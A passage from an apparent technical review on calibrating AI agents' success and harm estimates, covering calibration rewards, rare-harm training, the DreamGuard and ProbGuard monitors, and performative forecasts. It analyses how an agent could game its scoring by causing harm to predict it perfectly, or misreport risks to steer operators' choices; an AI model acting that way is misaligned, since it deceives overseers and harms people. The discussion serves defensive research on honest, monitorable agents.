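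None of the four trained versions became detectably better at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as the main measure. But only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, so a small improvement could have gone unnoticed. The improvement between tasks was clearly larger than chance in only one version.

The training signal may explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, the reward pushes confidence down at every step, including the first, and the agent learns to expect failure on this kind of task. It can learn what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one only when some of the six succeed and others fail.

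The practical gain for an operator is limited. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to 56–66%. But if the operator had let the agent attempt only the half of the tasks it was most confident about, the success rate would have been about 36% before training and 35–36% after.

The results were partly different in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. The agent's success rate rose from 15% to 26%, and its AUROC within tasks improved by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole attempt. The calibration reward may not have caused this improvement, because the agent had sometimes stated no confidence, which counted as 50%, and training also changed how often this happened. Hathidara tried to separate the two effects with a control agent but could not. Even after improving, the agent's early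 estimates were not useful for this purpose, because the AUROC within tasks over the first three steps was still only about 0.5, which is no better than chance.

A model twice the size improved slightly in ALFWorld, but this could be due to chance. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the agent succeeded too rarely for its confidence to be judged.

Hathidara also used recordings of the untrained agent in WebShop to compare six forms of the calibration reward, including the Brier score, the log score and the improper reward based on |q − Y|. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, and Hathidara concluded that the form of the reward matters less than having one. That holds for ranking, which is what AUROC measures, but the comparison doesn't show that an improper reward would produce usable probabilities.

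### Fitting a separate calibrator afterwards

Developers can also leave the agent unchanged and fit a second model that predicts from the agent's outputs whether it will succeed. In Hathidara's recordings from all three environments, the untrained agent's uncertainty about which words to write predicted success better than its stated confidence.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, built a calibrator from this kind of evidence. They recorded the probability that the agent gave to each token it wrote during a task, and used these probabilities to compute 48 numbers describing the run. These included how confidence changed between steps, how unstable it was within a step, its level at the start and end, and the length of the run. They then fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability.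 A model this simple needs only a few hundred runs with known outcomes, and its weights show which of the numbers matter.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the calibrator had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.45 for the agent's stated confidence. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the ECE fell from 0.66 to 0.03. Much of that reduction probably came from the base rate again, since the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64.

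The calibrator worked well on new tasks only if they resembled the ones it was fitted on. When fitted on simple factual questions, it had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, slightly better than a calibrator fitted on HotpotQA itself, but an ECE of 0.30 on GPQA. A calibrator fitted on multiple-choice exam questions had an ECE of 0.50 on Humanity's Last Exam. Fitting on seven sets of tasks at once worked better, giving an ECE of 0.12 on a held-out eighth set.

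Zhang and colleagues did not compare their calibrator with training the agent itself, but the studies of RLCR and Rewarding Doubt included separate calibrators. The table shows the better of two classifiers from the RLCR study, each a full language model that read the question and the answer. It also shows a small classifier from the Rewarding Doubt study that read the model's internal activity.

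| Trained on | Tested on | ECE, reward / calibrator | AUROC, reward / calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (RLCR) | HotpotQA | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.69 / 0.66 |
| HotpotQA (RLCR) | six other sets | 0.21 / 0.24 | 0.68 / 0.58 |
| Maths (RLCR) | maths | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.78 |
| Maths (RLCR) | five other sets | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| TriviaQA (Rewarding Doubt) | TriviaQA | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
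| TriviaQA (Rewarding Doubt) | medical exams | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| TriviaQA (Rewarding Doubt) | common sense | 0.29 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.54 |

Training with the reward did about as well as the other approach on familiar questions and better in every case on unfamiliar ones, though sometimes only slightly. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model can judge its answers better if it uses the same internal knowledge that produced them. They also point out that the model has to keep adjusting its confidence as its answers improve during training, which may make what it learns more robust.

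A separate calibrator plays no part in the agent's reward, so it gives the agent no incentive to fail on purpose. Developers can also refit it easily, which they may have to do after any further training of the agent. When Hathidara trained an agent on recordings, it came to assign such high probabilities to its own wording that its uncertainty about words no longer predicted success in TextWorld or WebShop. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator reads the whole run, so in the form they tested, developers can use it to warn people about a result but not to stop a harmful action beforehand.

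### From task failure to harm

All these methods trained models to predict success. Predicting harm requires separate labels, which could come from a simulator that includes the consequences of actions, from incident records or from a judge. Tan and colleagues warn that errors in judging answers can carry over into a model's confidence. If a judge of harm regularly overlooks leaked data, the agent will learn to predict that leaking data is safe.

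Developers would also have to change the outcome they assign to each step. Hathidara assigned every step the outcome of the whole attempt. If H is an outage within an hour, the outcome used to score the estimate for a switch at noon should depend only on what happens between noon and one o'clock, and an estimate made after an outage should earn no reward for predicting that outage.

The weakness Hathidara found would also matter more. Knowing which tasks tend to go wrong helps an operator decide what to give the agent, but a grid controller has to know whether this switch is dangerous now, which is closer to distinguishing between attempts at the same task. Simulated runs that start from the same saved state but use different actions could provide the missing comparisons.

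Confidence reward hacking takes a more serious form when the target is harm. Suppose harm costs the agent 1, and a Brier term with a weight of 2 rewards accurate estimates. If the agent is in a situation where harm has a 70% chance, an honest estimate earns

−0.70 − 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = −1.12

on average. Making the harm certain and predicting it at 100% earns −1. To remove this incentive, the penalty for harm has to be at least as large as the weight of the Brier term. Even then, an agent that can influence the outcome raises other problems for honest forecasting.

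Developers may want to penalise underestimates of harm more than overestimates. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that are still highest on average when a model reports the true probability, but that penalise errors in one direction more than in the other. In most of their experiments, the models' remaining errors shifted in the intended direction. They designed the rewards for confidence in answers, but the same mathematics would apply to estimates of harm.

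The model must also state probabilities on a finer scale. A model that states its confidence from 0 to 10 can't express a risk between 0% and 10%, and even whole percentages are too coarse for the grid controller's threshold of 0.2%. Adding a term like Hathidara's to the reward would be worse, because a controller that knew a switch was completely safe would get the highest reward by stating a 14% risk, and would then never switch anything. Even without these problems, training would be weaker because the Brier score is insensitive to small risks. A controller that puts a 1% risk at 0.1% loses only 0.00008 of its reward per switch.

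## Training on harms that almost never occur

A proper scoring rule favours the true probability whatever its size, but when harm is rare, the penalty for getting the probability wrong is tiny. The table shows how much an error by a factor of ten adds to an agent's expected loss per case. (Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better in both columns.)

| True risk | Stated risk | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
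|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.00008 | 0.0067 |

Under the Brier score, an agent gains 250,000 times as much from correcting a tenfold underestimate of a 50% risk as from correcting a tenfold underestimate of a 0.1% risk. Under log loss, it gains about 600 times as much. Both scores also penalise a tenfold overestimate of a small risk more than a tenfold underestimate (100 times as much under the Brier score), although underestimates are the worse mistake for the grid operators.

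The choice of score also affects how fast a network learns. A network usually computes a number z, which can be positive or negative, and converts it to a probability q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each training case then moves z by an amount proportional to the slope of the loss, which is

q − y for log loss, and 2(q − y)q(1 − q) for the Brier score,

where y is 1 if harm followed and 0 if it did not. If q is 0.0001 and harm occurs, the slope is about −1 for log loss but only −0.0002 for the Brier score. Once an estimate has fallen close to zero, the Brier score can hardly pull it back up. Even with log loss, training is uneven. If harm follows 1 in 1,000 cases and the network learns from batches of 256, about 77% of the batches contain no harm, and each of those pushes the estimates slightly lower.

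Log loss is therefore the better choice for small risks, but it can't make up for missing evidence. If 1 in 1,000 switches causes an outage, 10,000 switches produce about ten outages, and the controller has to learn from those ten which switches are dangerous.

### Oversampling harmful cases

Developers can copy the harmful cases until they make up half of the training data, so that nearly every batch contains some. The network then learns probabilities for a world in which half of all actions end in harm. Copying multiplies the odds of harm, p/(1 − p), by the same factor in every situation, so developers can undo it afterwards:

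true odds = learned odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)].

Here π is the real base rate and π′ is the base rate in the training data. If copying raised harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2, the correction divides the learned odds by 999. A learned probability of 50% then becomes 0.1%, and 67% becomes 0.2%, which is the grid controller's threshold. Without the correction, the controller would refuse almost every switch. With it, small errors in high learned probabilities still cause large errors in the corrected ones, because 99% becomes 9% and 99.9% becomes 50%.

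Many researchers who balance their data never check whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. The review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) examined 71 empirical studies, none of which reported a measure of calibration. In tests with logistic regression, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing did not improve AUROC and greatly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome, especially when the outcome was rarer.

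SMOTE creates artificial cases instead of copies, for example by taking a point halfway between two similar recorded outages. This changes what the harmful cases look like as well as how many there are, so the formula above no longer applies. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried the formula on models trained with SMOTE and found that it did not help. The average ECE was 0.090 before and 0.096 after. Fitting a correction curve to data held back from training reduced the ECE to 0.026, but the held-back data must contain harmful cases in their real proportion, and developers have too few of these cases.

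Discarding harmless cases also balances the data, but it throws most of the data away. In one of Liu's data sets, with 70 common cases for every rare one, this left about 50 training cases and raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the damage mainly to the small number of cases, because a comparison model trained on equally few did just as badly. However, the comparison model's data were also balanced, so its poor result could be due to the lack of data, the false base rate or both. Corrections to the model's estimates also need checking. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, show that a popular correction, which fits an S-shaped curve, may be suitable only if it would also have worked for a model trained on all the data.

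None of these methods adds information about harm. Copying ten outages 999 times still leaves only ten distinct examples, and a network trained on so many copies may memorise their details instead of learning what the outages have in common.

### Near misses

Near misses give developers more labels. Suppose that 2% of switches push a neighbouring line above 95% of its limit, and that 5% of these near misses turn into outages. The risk of an outage per switch is then 2% × 5% = 0.1%. On average, 10,000 switches will produce about 200 near misses and 10 outages, so a model has twenty times as many examples of lines under strain as of outages.

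To turn a near-miss rate into a risk of harm, developers need the link between the two:

P(H) = P(near miss) × P(H | near miss) + P(no near miss) × P(H | no near miss).

Only the ten outages provide evidence about this link, so even its average value is uncertain by about a third. A model trained only on near misses leaves out the second product, which covers harm that occurs without a near miss of the recorded kind, such as an outage caused by a broken switch.

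The link between near misses and outages may also vary between situations. Suppose that 8,000 of the switches affect lines with a backup and 2,000 affect lines without one, and that near misses follow 2% of both. Two of the 160 near misses on lines with a backup become outages, as do eight of the 40 on lines without one. The true risks per switch are therefore 0.025% and 0.4%. A model that applies the average link estimates both risks at 0.1%, which is below the threshold, so the controller switches in both situations. Each switch that affects a line without a backup then loses 2,000 euros on average.

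NASA had no tested link of this kind when it took the eroded seals of the Space Shuttle's boosters as evidence of safety.

### Simulated harm

A simulator can produce thousands of outages without cutting off any customers, and developers can start it in states that are rare on the real grid. Starting in rare states is a form of oversampling, so the estimates again need to be corrected for how often those states really occur. Unlike copying, simulation provides new examples of harm, but only from causes that someone built into the simulator. If it leaves out relays that stick in cold weather, a controller won't learn about that cause of failure, however many simulated outages it trains on.

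Developers can use real records to correct the simulator's overall outage rate. If 0.5% of simulated switches cause an outage but only 0.1% of real ones do, they can divide the simulated odds by about five. This works only if the simulator exaggerates the risk by the same factor everywhere. If it exaggerates the risk on quiet lines and understates it on loaded ones, the corrected average will be right, but the estimates for loaded lines will still be too low. Developers need data from real outages on both kinds of line to detect this.

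### Training losses that target extreme events

When harm comes in different amounts, such as the energy that customers fail to receive, developers can change the loss so that it puts more emphasis on large amounts. Wessel and colleagues tried two ways of doing this in their study of UK wind speeds. Their ordinary loss was a score that adds up the Brier score over every possible wind-speed threshold. The first method added a penalty for poor tail calibration:

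loss = average score + γ × tail miscalibration,

where γ sets the weight of the penalty. The second method kept the score but, at γ = 5, counted thresholds above 12.5 metres per second six times as heavily as the others.

For the simplest statistical model, the penalty improved tail calibration by 65% but made overall calibration 187% worse. The improvement in the tail was still larger in absolute terms, because the model's overall calibration had been good to begin with. For a neural network, the penalty improved average tail calibration by only 2%. Extra weight on high thresholds improved it by 49% and improved overall calibration by 10%.

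Wessel and colleagues also trained the same network 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. The versions all had similar scores and similar overall calibration, but some were fairly well calibrated for extreme winds and others were far off. Developers who pick the version with the best score therefore leave its tail calibration to chance. Both methods reduced the differences in tail calibration between versions.

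These "extreme" winds occurred in about 2.5% of cases. A harm that follows 1 in 1,000 actions is 25 times rarer, and changing the loss function cannot add examples of it to the training data.

### Learned models of consequences

An agent can also predict harm in two parts, by first predicting the states an action may lead to and then the chance of harm in each:

P(H | history, a) = Σ P(next state | history, a) × P(H | next state).

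The sum runs over the possible next states. The first factor comes from a world model, a network that learns how the agent's surroundings respond to its actions. This division is useful when harm is rare because the world model can learn from every recorded action, including the harmless ones. Only the second factor needs examples of harm. But errors accumulate, since a prediction several steps ahead starts from the model's own earlier predictions.

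In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin measured this effect in three systems that choose their actions from camera images: a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car on a two-lane track. The unsafe outcomes were leaving the track, letting the pole tilt by more than 6 degrees, and crossing the lane boundary. The researchers balanced safe and unsafe cases in the training data, then corrected the probabilities on separate data. These are the results for one of their two-part predictors:

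| System | Frames ahead | Unsafe outcomes predicted as safe | ECE before correction | ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated racing car | 60 | 18% | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| | 120 | 27% | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| | 180 | 36% | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| Simulated cart-pole | 10 | 4% | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| | 20 | 25% | 0.143 | 0.008 |
| | 30 | 28% | 0.259 | 0.011 |
| Physical car | 30 | 32% | 0.066 | 0.004 |
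| | 60 | 35% | 0.123 | 0.074 |
| | 90 | 42% | 0.221 | 0.146 |

In all three systems, the predictor missed more dangers the further ahead it predicted, but in the simulated systems its corrected probabilities remained accurate. Mao and colleagues conclude that predicting a probability suits such uncertain systems better than predicting a yes or no. Their conclusion is reasonable, but a low ECE at long time spans is easier to achieve than it looks, because a predictor can achieve it by predicting the base rate.

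The correction worked much less well on the physical car, where the ECE at 90 frames was still about 15 percentage points. This may be because there was less data. The simulator supplied 240,000 labelled training samples for the racing car, while people had to label the physical car's images, just over 10,000, by hand.

The racing car was the only system where predicting the future state first was clearly better than estimating safety directly from images. In the other two systems, a simple direct network did as well as the best two-part predictor at the longest time span. Part of the problem is that the second part of the predictor is trained on real images but then used to classify predicted ones, which can be blurred or distorted. On 500 badly distorted images of the racing car, it classified 53% of the unsafe ones as safe, compared with 0.4% for normal images. Mao and colleagues reduced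 this to 7% by making several altered copies of each image and adjusting the network until it gave consistent, confident answers for all of them. They tested only the adjusted network's yes-or-no judgements, and training a network to be more confident could well make its probabilities less accurate.

These predictors estimate what will happen if the controller carries on as usual, so an operator couldn't use them to compare two actions. The unsafe outcomes were also mild and common. Mao and colleagues chose systems where they could collect many violations because real driving data contain few.

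### Dangers the sensors don't show

A world model can predict images well and still miss information that matters for safety. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this with a real robot arm and small, real failures in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* In one task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax exceeded 72°C. In the other, it tilted an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice, and more than five grains falling out counted as a spill.

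With only an ordinary camera, the wax safety system failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With a thermal camera as well, it lifted the pan every time. A test of the ordinary images alone might not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier using those images was right 87% of the time about whether the wax was too hot, mostly because the wax usually wasn't. Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about overheating, compared with 80% for the thermal images.

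Another model received ordinary images but was trained to predict the thermal ones too. Its safety system lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although at more varied temperatures and often earlier than necessary. Developers may therefore be able to use an expensive sensor during training and leave it out of the finished product. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but it couldn't estimate the wax's temperature.

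The rice task is closer to a hazard estimate, because the model predicted the probability of a spill before the arm moved. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model estimated a risk below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model with a touch sensor did so only once. These results don't fully test calibration, because looking only at spills makes any uncertain forecaster seem too optimistic. But half the bottles in the training data were full, so a calibrated camera-only model should have estimated a spill risk much nearer 50% for a steep pour.

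Kim and colleagues compensated by lowering the risk at which the arm stops, choosing a cutoff for each model that should let through about 12% of spills. The cutoff was 2% for the camera-only model and 24% for the model with touch. Both then spilled rice in 14% of trials with a full bottle. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the arm poured in 60% of trials with touch but only 18% without it. A cautious threshold can make up for poor estimates, but it also stops the robot from doing much harmless work.

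### DreamGuard

Software agents can cause harm through a series of steps that each look routine, such as finding an internal file, moving it to a shared folder and creating a public link. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a small world model to catch such sequences. A language model converts the task, the current situation and the proposed action into lists of numbers. The world model combines these with its summary of earlier steps to predict the state after the action. It then scores that state separately for immediate harm and for danger building up over several steps. The system uses these scores to allow, hold or block the action in about 25 milliseconds.

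The score for accumulating danger uses something like near misses. In runs that end in a hazardous action, that action gets the label 1, and the three steps before it get

exp(−(d − 1)/1.5),

where d is the number of steps to the hazardous action. The labels are therefore 1, 0.51 and 0.26 at one, two and three steps before it. All other steps get 0. This gives the model more to learn from, but its designers chose the rate of decay, so the resulting score is not a probability of harm. If a tenth of runs from some state reached a hazardous action exactly two steps later and the rest stayed safe, the ideal score would be about 5%.

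DreamGuard was much more accurate on new runs from the collection it had trained on, SafetyDrift, than on three other collections:

| Test collection | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, the detection and false alarm rates of DreamGuard and its competitors are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had about 27 safe runs and 27 unsafe ones, with one missed danger and one false alarm. Unsafe runs were also far more common than they would be in normal use. If 100 in 100,000 runs were unsafe, the SafetyDrift rates would mean 96 detections and about 3,700 false alarms. The AgentDojo rates would mean 77 detections and about 29,000 false alarms.

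Predicting the consequences reduced false alarms. When the researchers scored the current state instead of the predicted next one, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 10% to 25%, while the detection rate hardly changed. In 100 cases with a working GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases handled safely from 19% to 73% and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 94% to 90%.

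No real harm occurred in that test because the tools were imitations, and a language model judged the results. The labels in the recorded runs are also judgments. SafetyDrift came with its own labels. For the other collections, GPT-5.1 proposed which step was the first hazardous one and two people reviewed the proposals. The reviewers agreed on the exact step in 80–88% of cases. Lin, Yu and colleagues set the thresholds to limit false alarms and did not compare the scores with observed frequencies, so DreamGuard is evidence about detecting danger rather than calibrated estimates.

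### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, use a simpler model whose estimates people can inspect. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the household robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another and computes the risk r of eventually reaching an unsafe state:

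r(state) = Σ P(next state | state) × r(next state),

with r = 1 for unsafe states and r = 0 for states from which no unsafe state can be reached. Like Mao's predictors, it gives the risk of carrying on from the current situation and not the risk of a particular action.

Rare harm is a problem for any model that counts. If a dangerous transition never appeared in the records, its estimated probability would be zero. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding one imaginary observation to every transition that is physically possible. Suppose a state appeared 30 times in the records and has three possible successors, one of them harmful and never observed. The estimate for the harmful one is then

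(0 + 1) / (30 + 3) ≈ 3%.

If the true risk is 1 in 1,000, this estimate is about 30 times too high, almost entirely because of the imaginary observation. For driving, they use the raw counts, so the estimate for an unobserved transition is zero. They recorded only 30 runs per scenario or task, far fewer than their analysis requires for a guarantee.

In seven simulated driving scenarios, ProbGuard warned of every traffic violation or collision. It gave a warning when the estimated probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, and how early the warning came depended on that threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. At 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, one warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but ProbGuard also gave warnings on every safe drive, so its warnings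 did not distinguish safe drives from unsafe ones.

Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds. The training data may also have contributed, because the violation scenarios came from a program that generates traffic violations. If it did, the false alarms result partly from oversampling without the correction. Wang and colleagues describe the probabilities as well calibrated but report no comparison with observed frequencies.

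The household tests also ran in a simulator, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. Without monitoring, 41% of runs became unsafe and 59% completed the task. When ProbGuard stopped the agent whenever its chance of staying safe fell below 90%, 2.6% of runs became unsafe, but only 10% completed the task. About 87% of runs ended with neither harm nor a finished task. Warning the agent and asking it to reconsider worked better than stopping it, with 14% of runs unsafe and 48% completed.

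## Keeping estimates honest when they or the agent change the outcome

When ProbGuard warned the household agent of danger and the agent reconsidered, harm became less likely, so the estimate behind the warning no longer matched the risk. Useful hazard estimates often change the risk they predict, because people or machines act on them. Researchers call such predictions performative. A proper scoring rule gives the true probability the best expected score only if the forecast doesn't change that probability, so developers who train a controller with one can end up rewarding false estimates.

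### A warning that triggers at 5%

Suppose the chance of an outage is 10% if the grid operators do nothing and 0.1% if they step in, for example by starting a reserve generator. They step in only when the controller reports a risk above 5%. No single figure the controller reports can then be accurate. A figure above 5% is too high because the operators step in and reduce the risk to 0.1%, while a figure of 5% or less is too low because they do nothing and the risk stays at 10%.

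The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as before, where q is the stated risk and p the resulting one:

| Stated risk | Operators step in? | Resulting risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | no | 10% | 0.0998 |
| 5% | no | 10% | 0.0925 |
| 5.1% | yes | 0.1% | 0.0035 |
| 10% | yes | 0.1% | 0.0108 |

A report just above 5% scores best, and this is about 50 times the risk that remains after the operators step in. The same report also scores best under the log score.

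Operators could accept that, since the warning makes them step in when they should. But the controller would state 5.1% for very different risks. Suppose that the risk without intervention is only 1%. The controller can now give an honest estimate, because the operators don't step in at a stated risk of 1%, so the risk stays at 1%. But that estimate has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, which is worse than the 0.0035 for a false alarm at 5.1%. The controller gets its best expected score by stating 5.1% whenever the risk without intervention is above about 0.35%, whether it is 1% or 60%, so the operators learn very little from the number.

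Requiring calibration doesn't solve this. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions, even when the predictions shape the outcome. In the original example, the controller could come close to calibration by stating 5% in about half the cases and 5.1% in the rest. Outages would then follow about 5% of these nearly identical estimates. But the operators would leave half the cases at a 10% risk, and outages would be 50 times as common as if the controller always stated 5.1%. The paper similarly warns that such predictions can lead to poor outcomes while explaining none of the variation in them.

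### Rewards for making harm predictable

As with confidence reward hacking, a controller whose accuracy score also guides its actions can improve that score by making harm certain. If an outage has a 10% chance of happening, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. If the controller causes the outage, it can forecast it perfectly and score 0. A large enough penalty for harm removes this incentive. Developers can also record the agent's rollouts and train a separate estimator on them, so that its accuracy score can't affect the agent's policy.

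Even an estimator with no controls of its own can influence events through the people who read its forecasts. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, modelled this by letting the true probability drift towards the forecast:

new probability = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original probability,

where α measures the forecaster's influence. On the grid, customers who hear that an outage is likely might all charge their cars at once, which adds load and makes the outage likelier. Chan proved that under this model no strictly proper scoring rule makes the original probability the best report, unless that probability is 0%, 50% or 100%.

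The distortion can be large even when the influence is small. With α = 0.1 and an original risk of 10%, the forecaster gets the best Brier score by stating 5%, even though the risk after that forecast is 9.5%. For any original risk below about 5.6%, it does best to state zero. With α = 0.01, it still does best to state zero for original risks below about 0.5%, which includes the grid controller's threshold of 0.2%. The log score causes much less distortion here. With α = 0.01, the best report for an original risk of 0.2% is about 0.19%.

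The direction of the error depends on how people react to the forecast. In Chan's other model, extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win don't bother to vote. Forecasters then gain by overstating small risks instead of understating them. Developers who don't know which model fits their users can't tell which way to correct for the bias.

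Chan also considered audits that fine the forecaster for misreporting. If the forecaster is still rewarded with a proper score, larger fines reduce the error but never fully remove it. Combining audits with fixed pay does remove it, because the forecaster then gains nothing from a more predictable world. However, this assumes that audits are more likely to catch larger errors, which requires an independent way to tell what the true probability was. Chan also doubts whether the idea carries over to AI systems, which aren't paid a salary. Developers could use a simulator to estimate the probability themselves and train directly on the difference between their estimate and the system's, but this would miss any reaction the simulator doesn't include.

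### Estimates that come true once stated

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a forecast as honest if the forecaster still believes it after taking its effects into account. If f(q) is the probability of the event after a forecast of q, an honest forecast satisfies

f(q) = q,

which mathematicians call a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if f changes continuously. The 5% example has none because f jumps at the threshold.

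Several different forecasts can also each be accurate once published. In an example from the paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI published a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual chance of a run would match it. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer 10%, even though the bank would then probably survive.

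Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one honest forecast in which some other forecast scores better. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest. They simulated 948 random situations with five possible outcomes, using a rule equivalent to the Brier score. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities that resulted from it was 0.10, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

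When there are only two outcomes, such as harm and no harm, developers can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as they like, provided they know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But such a rule rewards accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. Suppose the probability can shift by as much as the forecast does, and developers want an error of at most one percentage point. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed, accuracy near 67% then counts about 4,000 times as much as accuracy near 50%. They proved that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance.

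Developers of hazard estimates could use this imbalance by making accuracy count most when the risk is near zero. The rule would then also favour the lowest self-fulfilling estimate, such as 10% in the bank example. But training this way might make the estimator less accurate for large risks. The guarantee also doesn't cover operators who act only when the estimate crosses a threshold, because a tiny change in the estimate can then change the risk by ten percentage points.

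No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes. This limit applies to a controller that forecasts "no outage", "local outage" and "city-wide outage" together.

Another approach changes the training instead of the score. Developers collect outcomes, adjust the forecasts to fit those outcomes as if they were fixed, release the new forecasts and repeat. The forecaster never gains by changing the outcome, and if the process settles, it settles on an honest forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 59% would fall to 10% over successive rounds, and one of 61% would rise to 90%, so the starting forecast would determine whether the bank was likely to survive. In the 5% example, the process never settles. The controller states 10%, few outages follow, and it learns to state 0.1%. Many outages then follow, and it goes back to 10%.

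### Asking about each action separately

The operators in the 5% example can avoid the problem by asking the controller for two estimates, one for each choice. It answers 0.1% if they step in and 10% if they do nothing, and both estimates are correct whatever the operators decide. These conditional forecasts have the same form as the estimates for a specified action defined earlier.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this works only if the forecast's conditions cover every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome. If operators hear "3% if you switch" and go ahead but put a repair crew on standby, the forecast still changes the outcome, so the controller should give separate figures for switching with and without the crew. Boeken and colleagues concede that developers may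 find it hard to show that they have covered every route.

Conditional forecasts also create an incentive to misreport, because only the forecast for the chosen action can be checked against an outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One option has a 50% chance of success and another has 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever the forecaster rates higher. If the forecaster is honest, its expected log score is −0.69. If it claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse one. The forecaster's expected score then rises to −0.56, because its accurate 25% forecast is scored and its false 20% forecast is never tested.

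With rare harms, this incentive usually leads to too much caution. Suppose switching a line carries a 0.1% risk and leaving it alone carries none. If the controller states 0.3% for switching, the operators leave the line alone and the controller gets a perfect score. It could block every profitable switch this way, and no one could prove it wrong. The incentive becomes dangerous when one option is very likely to cause harm. If one option carries a 10% risk and the other a 95% risk, the controller gains by stating 96% for the first, so that the operators choose the second.

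Othman and Sandholm proved that this is a general problem. If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it. Boeken and colleagues extended the result by showing that ordinary scores can't even guarantee an honest forecast for the action people actually take, if the scoring rule has to work however forecasts might influence actions.

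### Random actions, competition and other remedies

Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision-maker should sometimes choose at random. Every action a gets some probability P(a), and the forecaster's score for the chosen action is divided by that probability. If S(a) is the expected score of the forecast for action a, the overall expected score is

Σ P(a) × S(a)/P(a) = Σ S(a),

summed over all actions. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering the choice and does best to be honest about every action.

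This is not worth doing when one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose an option has a 90% chance of causing a million-euro outage, and the operators choose it at random once in 1,000 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions they would take it about ten times and lose about 9 million euros, as much as the best controller in the first grid example earned. They could choose it at random less often, but then its score would get a larger weight and training would need more data. Hudson adds that people often can't credibly promise to take a terrible action. The method is better suited to a simulator, where a random disaster does no real damage.

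Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. Two or more forecasters give estimates for every action, and each is scored on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. If a forecaster steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable action, its rivals benefit equally, so its own score doesn't rise.

Suppose both forecasters in Othman and Sandholm's example claim 20% for the better option. If one switches to the true 50%, the decision-maker, who goes by the most favourable forecast for each option, takes the better option. The honest forecaster then averages −0.69 and its rival −0.92, so the honest one gains 0.22 and its rival loses as much. Hudson proved that under this kind of zero-sum score, whenever no forecaster can gain by changing its report, the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasts for that action are honest. He also proved that no other rule that treats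 all outcomes alike guarantees this, so developers shouldn't expect such honesty to emerge by default.

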